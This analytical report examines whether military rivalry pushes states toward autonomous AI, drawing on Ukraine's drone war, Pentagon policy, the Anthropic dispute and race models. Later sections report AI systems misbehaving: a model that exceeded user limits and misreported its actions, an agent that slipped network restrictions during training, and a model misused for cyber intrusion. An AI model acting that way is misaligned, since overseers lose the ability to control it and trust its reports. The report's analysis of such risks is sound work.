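### How jamming creates a demand for autonomy

The war in Ukraine is the strongest test so far, because both sides face severe and lasting pressure and can get cameras, chips and engineers. The most common strike weapon in the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio.

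A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise, and it works best near a target it protects, where the drone most needs guidance. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is 10,000 times as strong. Even without jamming, pilots often lose contact in the last seconds because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends.

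Terminal guidance gets around this. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it. The drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a human has chosen the target, although the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost.

Armies can also counter jamming by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them. Russia began flying such drones in 2024 and used them in early 2025 to attack Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region. Ukraine soon flew its own. The cable cannot be jammed and lets the pilot steer all the way to the target, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. Jamming therefore forced both armies to adapt, but they could choose between more autonomy and cable control.

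### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Ukraine made nearly two million drones in 2024. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated that about 10,000 of them, or one in 200, had AI. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, so the kits would have been enough for fewer than one in a hundred, though other firms also supplied guidance modules.

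Bondar reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is the most quoted estimate, but it does not come from a controlled trial. The best units may get the best equipment, and pilots may save guided drones for targets that a computer can follow, so guidance may not explain the whole gain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a higher starting point of 20 to 40 per cent and a smaller gain.

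Even a small gain in accuracy would justify buying a tracking module. If a drone costs $500 and hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500 in drones. A module that adds $100 pays for itself once it raises the hit rate to 24 per cent. Commanders don't need good statistics to want one, so the small numbers in 2024 probably had more to do with supply and technical problems than with weak demand. Simple trackers lose targets that pass behind trees or blend into the ground.

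The effect of drones as a whole is much better documented. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives an estimate that they cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Human pilots flew the great majority of these drones, although people often cite such figures as evidence for autonomy.

A few weapons used in Ukraine can reportedly select or attack targets on their own. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had attacked targets without a human operator, on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, using an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. Wreckage can confirm which parts the drone uses but not how well it selects targets, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising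 the threat.

Ukraine has also used drones that coordinate with one another in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the firm Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. The drones coordinated the timing of their strikes automatically after a human had authorised the attack.

Official claims also need careful treatment. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. The agency said that AI took over when drones lost their connection, and that the attack hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. There is no independent count of how many drones finished the attack on their own.

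Ukrainian officials attribute their reliance on drones to battlefield need and cost. The record supports them, since the army was short of shells and soldiers, and first-person-view (FPV) drones were cheap. Prestige would explain very little of this, because a $500 quadcopter confers little of it. Each side copied the other's drones and countermeasures within months, which is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption. The war is weaker evidence that rivalry compels armies to let machines choose targets.

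### Staff work, intelligence and offices

Militaries have adopted AI more easily where a mistake does not immediately kill anyone. The American military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and suggests possible targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using it had matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is based on the unit's own account of its exercises, in which no enemy was trying to corrupt the data.

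Human approval can become a formality when software recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said a program called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If governments accepted that, much of what they now call decision support would fall under their rules for weapons.

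Intelligence agencies disclose little about their use of AI, so the best-documented case of AI use in a cyber operation comes from a company. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. By its account, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes produced fake passwords. China denied involvement.

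Militaries use AI most widely for administration. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to its roughly three million staff. The Pentagon also encourages programmers to use AI, but rules that took effect in September 2026 require a human to review any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

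### American strategy and rules on human judgment

In January 2026 the Pentagon said it would become an "AI-first" force. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine, which it did not publish. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's forecast that fast wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." The argument that competition forces states to adopt military technology thus appears in an official US document. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its current AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

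The doctrine is based on what rivals might do, since none has shown in combat that it can win with fully autonomous forces. Russia's experiments in Ukraine are some reason for concern, but they don't show that human approval has become too slow.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Supervised defences such as Phalanx are exempt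 from this review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also ordered a yearly review, because AI capabilities are changing rapidly. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could cut testing or weaken operators' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the public version of the directive still dates from 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have kept the revision private, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

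On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He mostly cited cost and the changing battlefield, saying that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had made precise strikes affordable to many. The war in Ukraine supports his point about cheap drones. Despite the command's name, its mission is to build and sustain "cost-effective unmanned capabilities", a term that also covers remotely piloted drones. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request also grouped autonomous and remotely operated systems together. Of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft and only about $1.2 billion was for software and for linking systems together.

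The planning team for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth explained the name by saying the English beat a larger French army in 1415 with a new technology, the longbow. Vincent points out that France won the Hundred Years' War. The longbow was also not new, since English archers had beaten the French at Crécy in 1346. France recovered without adopting massed archery, partly by investing in cannon.

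The command is still a plan, and a memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating on 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create it under existing law, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee had already proposed a similar command. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the defence committees will have new leaders from January.

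### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The two sides then disputed how the military could use Claude. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the company wanted a guarantee that the military would not put its models into fully autonomous weapons or use them for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses.

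The talks failed in February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He used two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one.

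Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, which the judge did not find. The appeals court held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear of risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. The exclusion remains in force. It bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still use it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

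In court, the Pentagon gave reliability as its reason, saying it feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. It had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would breach its terms. This evidence shows that the company's restrictions could get in the military's way, but not that Anthropic would disable a system in the middle of a fight. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

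Neither ruling decided whether the United States needs autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon chose to remove a capable model it was already using, which suggests it valued control over its suppliers more than immediate capability. It could do this because other American companies sell comparable models. Trump's June memorandum applies the same policy more widely. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that under the memorandum, suppliers need the government's approval to degrade or modify AI the military depends on, and agencies must prepare to buy from several suppliers.

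### China's programme

In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, said that "intelligent warfare" was approaching, and admitted that the Chinese military lagged far behind the world's leading forces. The American lead was real, as precision strike had shown, so China had a reason to want better technology, but this doesn't establish that AI is the best way to catch up.

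China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (some $245 billion), but China published no figure for AI. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI. The estimate predates the boom in large language models, so it is a poor guide to current spending.

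The visible programmes include drone swarms, robot dogs and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighter jets. Some appeared in the Beijing parade of September 2025, but a government may display weapons for prestige as much as for security. Observers can see from a parade that a vehicle exists, but they learn little about its software. Researchers in Xi'an said in 2025 that a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This claim is about speed and does not establish whether the assessments were good.

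China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, but in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sam Bresnick, another Georgetown researcher, read 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI and found repeated worries about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less combat data than Ukraine or Russia.

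### Delays, failed trials and distrust

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. It was the clearest American attempt to respond to China, but it had delivered only hundreds of systems by the deadline. The threat had not receded and money was available, so the shortfall is better evidence of a limited capacity to adopt the technology than of weak motivation.

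Some of the technology has failed in trials and in use. Reuters reported that in a navy trial off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. According to the Wall Street Journal, Ukrainian forces stopped using the Altius attack drone, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 after it crashed and missed targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

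Approvals are slow even for weapons that meet an obvious need. Drones had been killing soldiers in Ukraine for more than four years when, on 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to stop repeating one another's safety reviews of counter-drone weapons and to finish legal reviews within ten days. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

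Faster approval may expose other weaknesses. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps staff follow the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered too few projects to represent the Pentagon's AI work as a whole, and some of them were at an early stage.

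Soldiers also have reasons for caution. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which relied heavily on automated identification, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. More recently, Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and political scientist, surveyed officers at the army's and navy's war colleges and found that many supported adopting AI-enabled weapons they did not trust.

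## How strongly rivalry would force states to rely on autonomous AI

Some people think rivalry will make states rely on autonomous AI, meaning AI that carries out long tasks or takes consequential decisions without human approval of each step. They argue that autonomy gives a large advantage, because machines react faster than people, can fight in greater numbers than people can steer, and keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. In their view, rivals can see this advantage and copy it, and once they have, waiting for human approval becomes a handicap, so no state can safely hold back alone. Officers who support weapons they do not trust may reason similarly, expecting an enemy to use them anyway.

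*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asking in 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave an answer in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China.

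### States that depend less on their people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from weapons to government as a whole. It predicts that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation will fall behind countries that give AI more power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the countries that do this first to gain most, which gives governments a reason to start early.

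Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens to citizens once states rely on AI. They draw on Tilly's argument that rulers who needed soldiers and taxes had to bargain with the people who supplied them. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose less by neglecting its people's education or votes. They compare such a government to an oil state, which can pay its army and elite without taxing the public. If AI also ran the police and the army, there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each step makes the state stronger or cheaper to run.

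"Gradual Disempowerment" says that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This describes companies better than states, which rarely disappear. Rivalry would have to push states to rely on autonomous AI mainly through leaders' fear of falling behind.

Some of the pressure they describe is domestic. AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or disobey out of conscience, so a ruler might want them even without foreign rivals. In the adoption condition, *h* would then be negative for the ruler, as it was for the young Mamluk sultan whose gunmen protected him from his own emirs.

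The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while machines still need people to correct them, governments will continue to depend on people.

### Prediction and judgment

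*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) gives a reason to doubt that autonomy offers a large advantage in most military work. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a nearby school. AI makes prediction easier, but predictions are more useful when combined with good data and sound judgment. Wider use of AI therefore increases the need for both, and both are scarce in war.

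An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Logistics and administration: machines do well | Targeting: machines may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people do better |

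An enemy can also change which box a task falls in. If software recognises tanks, the enemy can disguise its tanks, corrupt the data the software learns from, or fight without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars between armies with AI to be longer and less decisive. The advantage *a* may be large at first and then shrink, as it did for poison gas in 1915.

Their argument is partly out of date. The 2020 essay describes AI as a tool for statistical prediction, but current models also write software and carry out long tasks, as in the cyber attacks in which Claude reportedly did most of the work. They also accept that one commander's decision can govern a great many machine actions when someone can specify the judgment in advance. Human judgment can therefore remain essential to war even if very few people exercise it.

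The size of *a* also depends on what we compare. Drones give an army a great advantage, and terminal guidance may too, but a human can still choose the target in both cases. To show that rivalry would force states to rely on autonomous AI, we need evidence of what an army gains by also letting the machine choose the target, and no public figures from Ukraine measure this.

### Copying, speed and the arms race label

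States can copy much of their rivals' autonomous AI, but because it is mostly software, they have to guess how far along those rivals are, and they can guess badly. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. A hidden capability can therefore create more pressure than a visible one if frightened officials assume the worst.

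Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, denies that states are in an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 per cent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre also cites Horowitz to support the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" in which the winner will be the country whose organisations best absorb the technology.

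Scharre is right that spending is low, but this does not weaken the forcing argument. A state that already has armed drones may need only new software to let them choose targets, so *k* is small and even a modest advantage would justify the change. Scharre himself thinks states face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He compares it with financial markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can stop states in this way.

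How much human approval slows a force depends on the task. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at the speed of sound arrives in about 73 seconds, so navies already let machines shoot such missiles down. In a drone attack, more operators can speed up approval. If each target takes a minute to check, one operator needs almost 17 hours to check 1,000 targets, but 50 operators need only 20 minutes. This requires more trained people, which is hardest for a country short of soldiers. Commanders can also approve an attack in advance by limiting the area, the time and the type of target.

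The last premise, that no state can safely abstain alone, fits some states much better than others. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and is fighting for its independence, so *V* is very high. The United States, Russia and China could lose a drone battle and still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. They might lose influence or fail to protect an ally, which matters to their governments but is much less serious than being conquered. A state can also adopt most military AI but keep it out of certain decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons.

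### When adopting is itself dangerous

The adoption condition has so far left out the harm that a technology may do to the state that adopts it. Suppose that adopting autonomous AI adds a probability *e* of a loss *L*, such as a war that nobody ordered. A state then adopts when

*q*·*a*·*V* + *r* > *k* + *h* + *e*·*L*.

In the earlier figures, *q*·*a*·*V* is 10 and *k* is 5. Suppose *L* is 1,000, ten times the stakes of the war, and *r* and *h* are left out. A state that believes *e* is 1 per cent then has a total expected loss of 15, which exceeds the expected gain of 10, so it holds back. A state that believes *e* is 0.2 per cent has an expected loss of 7 and adopts. The expected loss equals the gain when *e* is 0.5 per cent, so a state adopts if it believes *e* is lower than that.

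Leaders cannot measure *e* this precisely. They would have to run about 600 realistic simulations of a war to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, even once, a failure that happens once in 200 wars. Hegseth's memo in effect asserts that *e*·*L* is smaller than the harm from moving slowly, without estimating either.

The danger may also be shared. Suppose that a disaster would hit both states regardless of which one caused it, and that each adopter adds 0.4 per cent to its probability. Each adoption then costs both states 4. The payoffs to one state become:

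| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State does not adopt | 25 | 11 |
| State adopts | 26 | 12 |

Each state still does better by adopting, whatever its rival does, but only by 1. Both end up with 12, when they would have had 20 without the disaster and could have had 25 by holding back together. If *e* were 0.6 per cent, each would hold back out of self-interest. The danger therefore does the most damage when it is slightly too small to deter either state.

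Competition may also make states underestimate *e* or spend less on reducing it. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. To meet a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The deadline did not come from a rival's aircraft, but the case shows that schedule pressure can reduce testing even in peacetime. Armed forces routinely accept accidents of this size. They are much more careful with nuclear weapons, where *L* is far larger, and it is uncertain which approach they will take with AI.

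### Unreliable systems

A system that exceeds its orders raises *e* and lowers *a*, since a commander cannot plan around it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

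OpenAI had trained the model to give up less easily, and the company's head of safety systems said it was still difficult to balance persistence with obedience. An army would face the same problem, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator is useful only if it can overcome obstacles alone, but nobody can then stop it from going too far.

The case is good evidence that unreliability can make a more capable system less worth using, but weaker evidence about how states would act. OpenAI was still selling an earlier model while it withheld the upgrade, so the delay did it relatively little harm. A government that expected to lose a war might accept a model that OpenAI would not sell to the public.

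### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

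A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *g*, where *g* measures enmity between the teams. (Armstrong and colleagues call this *e*, but this report uses *e* for something else.) At *g* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s*·*g*. But the team already wins one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut in safety makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s*·*g*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

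*s* = *µ*/(*g*·*n*),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *g* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. If the two teams in the first example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

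In the adoption condition, a state either adopts or holds back, and it mainly compares the danger of adopting with the harm of losing a war. In the race model, every team takes part, and rivalry determines how careful each team is. The race model describes AI development better, since no leading developer seems likely to leave the field. The adoption condition suits a decision such as whether to remove human approval from a weapon. In both, a disaster can harm even those who were careful.

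In the race model, the first team to finish takes everything. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls the premise of "a single finish line and a single victor" misleading, because the United States and China are following different paths. If being second is almost as good as being first, *g* is low and teams in the model make much safer choices. The model also takes enmity as given, although officials may increase it by describing the competition as a race.

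### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* in September 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies host outside evaluators and coordinate with each other, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Evaluators need not slow a company much, but the steps that would slow it more depend on what its rivals do, as the two-state game predicts.

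OpenAI also stopped work voluntarily over safety concerns, despite commercial rivalry. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that got around network restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI halted the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

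After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. The next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported. These positions are compatible, because a channel can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which lowers the expected loss from adopting AI but does not reduce the gain. The dialogue is therefore evidence that both governments see a shared danger, but it gives very little reason to expect either to slow down.

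Fear of China may not explain Trump's refusal, since he also wants the economic growth that AI may bring. Companies have also encouraged this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale, two firms that promoted rapid military adoption, won large Pentagon contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. The firms may sincerely believe in the danger, but they profit when officials raise their estimates of *q* and *a*. Some politicians also cite China to argue against regulating AI at home, though domestic regulation is only indirectly connected with winning a war.

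### Weapons, command and AI research

Rivalry strongly pushes states to adopt autonomous functions in weapons where people are too slow or the enemy can cut the link to the operator. This covers missile defence, the last stretch of a drone's flight, and much of cyber warfare, where Scharre expects AI to spread fastest because operations already run at machine speed. The pressure to let machines choose targets over a wide area is moderate. It should be greatest at sea and in the air, where there are fewer civilians to mistake for soldiers, and for armies short of operators. On land, poor data reduce the advantage of autonomy, and pilots using cable-controlled or guided drones can do much of the same work. One drone's mistake usually does little harm compared with losing a war, so *e*·*L* only weakly discourages adoption unless thousands of drones share the same fault.

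Rivalry pushes states strongly towards command software that sorts information and suggests plans, but only weakly towards machines that decide whether to start, widen or end a war. Speed matters less in those decisions, and errors can be catastrophic. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old and the games were artificial, so the result is a poor guide to how current systems would perform, but it shows why a government would want strong evidence before handing over such decisions. Leaders also have a personal reason to refuse, because they would lose power. They have much less reason to protect their subordinates' discretion, so rivalry and self-interest could together lead them to automate decisions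 made at lower ranks.

Rivalry could do the most harm in AI research, where AI systems help to build their successors. The possible advantage is very large, because a better system may speed up work on the next one until a rival can no longer catch up. Outsiders cannot easily see how far a laboratory has got, and a disaster could reach countries that took every precaution. Leaders who believe all this will find it very hard to accept a long pause by one country alone. So far, though, competition between companies has driven this work at least as much as competition between states, and OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop for a while. Its rivals did not overtake it in the first days of the pause, so the episode cannot show what OpenAI, or the American government, would do if a Chinese laboratory were about to do so.
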